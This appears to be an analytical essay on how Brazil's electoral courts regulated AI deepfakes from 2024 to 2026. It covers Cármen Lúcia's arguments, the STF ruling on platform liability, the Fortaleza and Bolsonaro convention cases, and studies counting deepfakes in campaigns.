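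Bahia Notícias' *Inteligência Artificial ameaça liberdade do voto e impõe desafios inéditos* also quoted her as saying that by the time the person affected learns of the content and alerts the authorities, it has already spread. Her case for regulation depends on this delay. A free vote requires voters who can judge, but realistic fakes remove that ability and courts usually act too late to restore it. Restricting such fakes, and expecting platforms to act before a judge does, therefore protects freedom.

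The weak point in Cármen Lúcia's argument is the inference that a deceived voter is unfree. Politicians have always made false promises, and people who believe them still vote freely in the ordinary sense, so she needs a reason to treat fake videos differently. Verisimilitude is one such reason, because voters know that a candidate's promise may be false but have much less reason to distrust what seems to be a recording of the candidate speaking. This supports a rule against convincing fakes but not a ban on the pirate cartoon, so her own argument supports the narrower reading of Article 9-C.

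Cármen Lúcia's reported remarks include no measurement of how often convincing fakes mislead voters. She recalled that 94% of Brazilians trusted the electoral system before campaigns set out to discredit it. But she also said the TSE's main worry in 2022 was social networks and false claims about voting machines, and described AI as a new challenge. Because the loss of trust began before generative AI, it can show that sustained lying does harm, but not how much AI adds.

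She also gave the example of women candidates, calling the disinformation against them "cruel, sexist and demoralising" and arguing that attackers use candidates' honour and private lives to drive them out of politics. A fabricated sexual image can humiliate a candidate even if every viewer knows it is false. The general liability rules cover such attacks unevenly. The STF's list of grave crimes includes crimes against women because of their sex and cites the 2021 law on political violence against women. But if a judge treats an attack as only an ordinary insult to a candidate's honour, the platform is liable only after disobeying a court order.

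She confined these warnings to elections and democratic life. Her reported remarks in June 2026 do not address military AI, jobs or the possibility of people losing control of advanced systems. Her vote on Article 19 applies well beyond elections, but it concerns platforms' responsibility for what users post, whether or not AI produced it.

### Who decides what comes down

Critics accept that online lies can do harm, but doubt that platforms or courts will remove the right content. Fachin, who had voted to uphold the TSE's emergency powers in the 2022 election, opposed the majority on Article 19. He wanted structural regulation, preferably not from the judiciary, and called Brazil's experience of content moderation "terrible". He warned that if everyone has a duty to fight unlawful content, reckless investigations could reach journalists and teachers. His two positions are compatible, since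 a temporary power in the last days of an election is easier to contain than a permanent national rule.

*Dissidentes na era digital*, a critical essay on the ruling, objected that the STF was outsourcing regulation. Instagram, with 140.7 million users in Brazil, would have to decide which posts counted as "anti-democratic" or as "discrimination".

The financial incentives give these critics a good case. Under the STF's rules on grave crimes, a platform may have to pay damages for leaving unlawful content online, but it owes no compensation for removing a lawful post that a court later orders restored. A cautious company will therefore delete doubtful posts, and a lawful campaign video restored after polling day is of little use to the candidate. Cármen Lúcia's point about speed thus applies to mistaken removals too. Cortez and Pilati support the ruling but acknowledge that broad liability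 encourages excessive removal, while broad immunity encourages platforms to ignore harm.

Brazil's Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br) had proposed a middle course in its *Nota pública sobre a constitucionalidade do artigo 19 do Marco Civil*. It defended Article 19 for platforms in general but favoured wider liability for social networks and search engines when they do not act as neutral intermediaries. The STF adopted something similar when it presumed fault for paid promotion. For elections, paid promotion seems the safest place to be strict, because the platform has accepted money for the content and has had a chance to check it. Article 9-E does not distinguish between advertisements and posts by ordinary users.

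### Her earlier decisions on free speech

Cármen Lúcia's best-known opinion on free speech opposed prior control. She was rapporteur in ADI 4815, in which the STF unanimously held in June 2015 that biographers do not need permission from their subjects or the subjects' families. Someone defamed in a book can seek damages or a right of reply after publication.

Her vote on 20 October 2022 is harder to reconcile with that principle. The TSE voted four to three to uphold an order that stopped the production company Brasil Paralelo from releasing a documentary about the 2018 stabbing of Jair Bolsonaro until 31 October, the day after the presidential run-off. Cármen Lúcia voted with the majority, but she stressed that censorship could not return to Brazil, called the case exceptional, and said the court should reverse the order if it turned out to be censorship. The order was still prior restraint,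 even though it was brief, because it blocked the film before the public could see it.

The two votes are consistent only if the last days of an election justify a temporary exception to the rule against prior control. That exception is defensible, because damages paid after the election can't change votes already cast, but it doesn't justify a year-round deepfake ban. The duty to label is easier to reconcile with the 2015 ruling, because it lets people publish and gives the audience more information.

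She returned to artistic freedom on 23 July 2026, at the launch of a book on Brazilian democracy that she wrote with the political scientist Heloisa Starling. She argued that art is the only space of transgression that the rule of law permits, and that dictators want to subordinate it, according to Crítica's *Democracia está nas mãos do povo, não em palácios, diz Cármen Lúcia* (2026). She was not discussing AI or campaign videos, but her view gives her a good reason to want an exception for satire, which the rules she wrote in 2024 left judges to infer.

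## How courts applied and then narrowed the deepfake ban, 2024–2026

Judges began deciding what the ban covered months before the municipal elections of October 2024, as prospective candidates for mayor and councillor posted their first AI clips. The TSE at first read the ban strictly, but on 1 September 2026, less than four months after Cármen Lúcia left the court, it limited the ban to realistic content used as election advertising.

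### What the 2024 studies counted

The fullest record of the early rulings comes from IDP, a law school and research institute in Brasília. In *Construindo Consensos*, Caballero, Ammon and colleagues (2024) searched the TSE's website and the legal database Jusbrasil for decisions issued after the 2024 resolution that used the word "deepfake". By 19 September 2024 they had found 57 decisions by regional courts. They could examine 56, because one case was sealed. The courts of Pernambuco and Santa Catarina issued nine each, and Paraná's issued seven.

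The regional courts treated the content as electoral in 34 decisions and as non-electoral in 14, and the question did not apply in the other nine. Brazilian lawyers call non-electoral content an "electoral indifferent", meaning political talk or humour too loosely tied to a candidacy for electoral law to govern. In about a quarter of the cases, the complaint therefore failed whether or not the clip was a deepfake. Only 22 decisions relied on the articles that the 2024 resolution had added or rewritten, including Article 9-C, and some courts discussed digital manipulation without mentioning deepfakes. The courts had little guidance, as the TSE's public repository of its own rulings on AI was still empty when the researchers checked it that August.

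Of these 57 disputes, 51 concerned content published before the official campaign opened on 16 August. Before that date, the elections statute lets aspiring candidates promote themselves as long as they do not explicitly ask for votes. But the TSE's standing rules penalise early material that carries electoral content in a form forbidden during the campaign. A deepfake appears to be such a form, so a judge could punish one without finding any request for votes. The TSE was divided on this point in 2026.

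For a second study, the election observation group Transparência Eleitoral Brasil looked for the clips themselves, monitoring TikTok from 4 September to 28 October 2024. Its coordinator, Ana Claudia Santano, published the results as *Uma aproximação ao uso de inteligência artificial nas eleições brasileiras* in the journal *Populus* in December 2025. The observers followed 975 accounts belonging to candidates, influencers and media outlets, searched the site for terms such as "AI" and "deepfakes", and ran suspicious videos through a free detection tool. They found 20 suspected AI videos. Santano reports that most were jokes or satire and that none seemed likely to affect a race. She adds that harmless-looking satire can still break other laws, citing clips that imagined a romance between Tabata Amaral and Pablo Marçal, two candidates for mayor of São Paulo, which could amount to political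 violence against a woman.

Santano treats the result as early confirmation that the resolution worked, but twenty videos cannot support that conclusion. Searching for "AI" and "deepfakes" favours clips that people already discuss as artificial, whereas anyone trying to deceive voters would leave those words out. The group also had to limit its search to TikTok, partly because Meta had shut down CrowdTangle, the tool researchers used to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Even a complete count would not show whether the ban had deterred campaigns or few had wanted to use deepfakes anyway.

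The IDP figures have different gaps. The search closed 17 days before the vote and missed rulings that described a deepfake without using the word. It also left out unappealed decisions by local electoral judges, who are the first to hear cases in municipal elections. Several decisions may concern the same clip. Most importantly, courts see only the fakes that somebody notices and reports. Messaging apps came up in 22 of the decisions, but a clip that convinces everyone in a closed group never reaches a court.

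### The strict reading: Fortaleza

Evandro Leitão, who narrowly won the 2024 race for mayor of Fortaleza, had posted a TikTok video in which Barack Obama, Taylor Swift, Tom Cruise and Cristiano Ronaldo appeared to endorse him. AI had altered their speech so that each said a slogan meaning roughly "I'm with Leitão". A local judge fined him R$15,000. The regional court of Ceará overturned the fine, and Justice Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva restored it at the TSE.

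Leitão appealed to the full court and lost. According to the TSE's *Regimental Appeal in Electoral Special Appeal No. 0600201-63.2024.6.06.0118* (2026), the ban has an "objective nature". Falsifying digital content for electoral purposes is enough to break it, "regardless of proof of potential to mislead the voter". This is close to the literal reading of Article 9-C. The drawback is that the ban also covers content unlikely to mislead voters. In this case, few people in Fortaleza would probably have concluded that Taylor Swift had taken sides in their mayoral race.

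The ruling also weakens the argument that the fine applies only to anonymous posts, because Leitão had used his own profile. Fortaleza was not the first case of its kind. In support, the TSE (2026) cited a May 2025 decision in which Justice Floriano de Azevedo Marques, ruling alone, upheld the Pernambuco court's finding that an Instagram video with an altered face and voice was illegal.

Leitão kept his office. His opponents had filed a complaint about irregular advertising, which can lead to a fine or removal of the content, but a politician can lose a registration or mandate only through a separate action for abuse of power. No politician lost a candidacy or an office in the deepfake cases described here, and it is unclear whether any did in the hundreds of other rulings. The documented penalty for a deepfake has so far been modest. Leitão's fine was R$15,000, about the middle of the legal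 range, and it was confirmed a year and a half after the vote.

### The March 2026 rules

Cármen Lúcia presided over the session of 2 March 2026 at which the TSE unanimously approved *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026), which revised the rules for the general election. Nunes Marques, whom she had chosen as rapporteur, presented the text after receiving 326 suggestions on election advertising. In his vote, he called her 2024 text "solid" and said that his changes were not a package for threatening and punishing campaigns.

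Nunes Marques left the deepfake ban as Cármen Lúcia had written it and added other rules. The best-known is a blackout on new AI content that begins 72 hours before the vote. He wanted it to prevent "unwanted surprises" at the most critical moment. The blackout does not cover older material, so a lawful, labelled clip posted on the Wednesday before a Sunday election can stay online.

The revision also bars chatbot providers from letting their systems rank candidates, recommend one or express a preference, even when the user asks. The systems may not generate sexual images of candidates either. The revision closed the gap in Article 9-E that had exempted labelled deepfakes from platforms' joint liability. Platforms that know of a removal order must also take down copies of the content without waiting for a new order.

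The advertising rules still do not apply to messages that individuals send consensually, in private or in restricted groups. The exemption protects ordinary conversation, but it also means that the ban does not cover a deepfake shared in a family WhatsApp group. The free-expression organisation Artigo 19 (2026) saw progress in the revision but also ambiguities and gaps that it expected the courts to resolve.

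Researchers at IDP and Jusbrasil counted 403 electoral court decisions on deepfakes since 2020. Correio do Povo's *Decisões sobre deepfakes na Justiça Eleitoral crescem 356% em 2026* (2026) reports that such decisions increased by 356% in 2026, to about four and a half times the number in the comparison period. The increase is hard to interpret without knowing which period that was. If it was 2025, when Brazil held no regular elections, much of the rise follows the electoral calendar. If it was 2024, litigation grew sharply from one campaign to the next.

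### The Bolsonaro video

The Liberal Party (PL) nominated Senator Flávio Bolsonaro for president at its convention on 25 July 2026, according to Correio Braziliense (2026). His father, former president Jair Bolsonaro, could not speak there because he was serving a 27-year sentence for leading a coup attempt, so the party showed an AI version of him. The figure described itself as "imprisoned and silenced by an arbitrary decision" and asked supporters to receive Flávio "with open arms", according to TVT News' *TSE forma maioria para não punir Flávio Bolsonaro* (2026).

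The federation of parties behind President Lula asked the TSE to remove the video and punish its use as early campaigning with a deepfake. Flávio's lawyers replied that the party had told the audience the video was AI-generated, that a watermark confirmed this, and that nobody had explicitly asked for votes. They called the figure a "technological doll" (Mac Cord and Souza, 2026). The first two points should not have mattered, because the ban covers even labelled and authorised deepfakes.

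Within five days of the convention, Alexandre de Moraes at the STF and Nunes Marques at the TSE had taken opposing positions, according to Correio Braziliense's *Uso de IA na disputa divide STF e TSE* (2026). By mid-August, the TSE's members were divided over the reach of the ban and unsure what penalties to apply, according to Fuzeira's *O que esperar do veredicto do TSE sobre o uso de deepfakes* (2026). They were unanimous in another AI case on 14 August, when they confirmed a partial injunction over an Instagram video about Flávio Bolsonaro that Lindbergh Farias, a politician from Lula's party, had posted (TSE, 2026). The legal grounds included the transparency rules for synthetic content.

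The court decided the convention case on 1 September, with Nunes Marques as rapporteur. Meio News' *TSE define condições para conteúdo de IA ser considerado deepfake* (2026) gives the clearest breakdown of the votes.

| Question | Result | Dissenters |
|---|---|---|
| Should the court act against the video? | No, 4–3 | Cueva, Azevedo Marques, Estela Aranha |
| Does the deepfake ban cover only election advertising? | Yes, 5–2 | Cueva, Azevedo Marques |
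| Does streaming a convention online automatically turn an endorsement made there into early advertising? | No, 4–3 | Not named separately |

Accounts of the ruling differ on two points. Meio News describes the first vote as the refusal of an urgent request, which would leave room for a later decision on the merits, while TVT News describes it as a refusal to impose a fine. AP's *Brazil’s electoral court sets new standards for AI deepfakes* (2026) reports that the 5–2 vote was on the definition of a deepfake. Meio News and TVT News report that it was on the limit to the ban, and Meio News names the two judges who dissented on that point.

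The court now clearly defines a deepfake as synthetic content, made or manipulated with AI or equivalent technology, that creates, reproduces or alters the image, voice or speech of a living, dead or fictitious person and is realistic enough to pass for a genuine recording. Coura (2026), in *TSE define critérios para alcance de deepfake e livra PL de punição*, sums up the majority's requirement as realism and verisimilitude. Cármen Lúcia had also singled out verisimilitude in June, when she explained why fakes endanger the freedom to vote. By requiring it, the court moved towards her argument and away from the literal wording of her rule.

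Yet the realism test seems to have had little to do with the result. The video was designed to reproduce Bolsonaro's face and voice, but Flávio won because the majority did not regard it as advertising. Nunes Marques reasoned that the message was addressed to party members and contained no explicit request for votes, and that streaming the event did not change that. Judges must look at the content, language, intended audience and context.

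### The case for the dissent

According to TVT News, the dissenters argued that the AI manipulation should count in its own right, whether or not anyone had asked for votes. This fit their earlier positions. Cueva had written the Fortaleza judgment, Azevedo Marques had called in June for preventive measures against deepfakes (Coutinho, *TSE aposta em cooperação com plataformas e restrições a conteúdo sintético*, 2026), and Aranha had defended voters' right to authenticity in an August speech (Meio News, *Ministra do TSE alerta para avanço da IA*, 2026). But Aranha accepted that the ban covers only advertising, so she must have disagreed with the majority about the video itself.

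The resolutions give the dissent good support. Article 3-C applies the bans outside the campaign period too, and the rule on early advertising supports the same reading. The March revision had also added that internal party advertising on the internet must follow the statute's online advertising provisions where they apply. If a realistic deepfake endorsing a presidential candidate falls outside these rules, it is not obvious what Article 3-C adds to the deepfake ban.

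The majority can answer by citing the statute, which outranks any resolution. Congress protected political statements made before the campaign unless they explicitly ask for votes, and the TSE may not restrict that right through its own rules. The ban is therefore easier to defend legally if it is limited to advertising. The majority's claim about the audience is much weaker, because PL delegates hardly needed persuading to support Flávio Bolsonaro and the video's value lay largely in reaching people online.

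Six of the seven judges had approved the March rules alongside Cármen Lúcia. The seventh, Dias Toffoli, joined as one of the three STF members after she left, and the majority needed his vote. Nobody can know how she would have voted. She had called the rule an absolute prohibition in her 2024 slides, which suggests she might have dissented, but she could have considered the ban absolute and still thought it applied only to advertising.

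### Which 2024 cases might now end differently

Leitão would probably still lose under the September test, because he posted the video on his own profile to support his candidacy, and altered footage of real celebrities can easily look like a recording. But he would have a new defence, since a judge must now ask whether the video looks real, and a crude enough edit would be lawful. In his case the TSE refused to consider whether the video could mislead anyone. The two rulings are consistent if "realistic" describes how the clip looks rather than its effect on voters. A lifelike fake of Obama would then be illegal even if nobody believed he had endorsed the candidate. Whether the video looks real enough is also a question in the Pernambuco case.

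The bigger change affects the pre-campaign disputes that dominate the IDP study. A politician who posts a realistic deepfake before 16 August can now argue that it isn't advertising, so the ban doesn't apply. If that argument succeeds, the 14 decisions that found no electoral content would stand, but some of the 34 that did find it might not.

The narrowing most clearly benefits cartoon parody. The pirate video no longer counts as a deepfake, even in an official campaign. The reference to AI "or equivalent technology" may also exclude some conventional editing that the 2024 wording covered. But a party can now plausibly show a convincing synthetic endorsement from a dead founder at its convention and stream it nationwide. The court said only that streaming does not automatically make such a message advertising, so a court could still rule against a bolder script.

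### The October 2026 campaign

AI content was plentiful by the first round on 4 October. VigIA, a project of the fact-checking agency Lupa, analysed 920 items made with AI and classified 554 as deepfakes, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Deepfakes dominam publicações com IA nas eleições, aponta Lupa* (2026). The study covered 40 days of the campaign. Meio News' *Deepfakes circulam nas redes durante campanha eleitoral mesmo com proibição* (2026) reported that only 371 of the items, about 40%, disclosed the use of AI.

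Lupa's classification doesn't establish 554 violations, because a judge would have to find that each clip was both realistic and advertising. Comparing these numbers with the 20 TikTok videos from 2024 wouldn't measure growth either, because the two projects searched differently. Still, the numbers make it hard to argue that the TSE's ban kept campaigns and their supporters away from deepfakes. Compliance with the labelling duty was also poor, which is less surprising because a missing label alone carries no fine.

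False endorsements were the most common use of AI in the campaign, and some reached millions of views, according to Verificado's *Cómo la inteligencia artificial está influyendo en la desinformación electoral en Brasil* (2026). Leitão's video and the convention video were also synthetic endorsements. However, view counts don't measure belief, and nobody has established that these clips changed votes.

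The run-off between Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro brought still more litigation. By 22 October the TSE had a record 804 cases, covering every kind of dispute, and Meio News' *TSE bate recorde com 804 ações na reta final do 2º turno* (2026) named deepfakes and the campaigns' WhatsApp channels among the court's main difficulties. The channels are harder to police than public posts, but they should not qualify for the private-message exemption, because it covers individuals writing to a restricted group and a campaign channel can broadcast to any number of followers.
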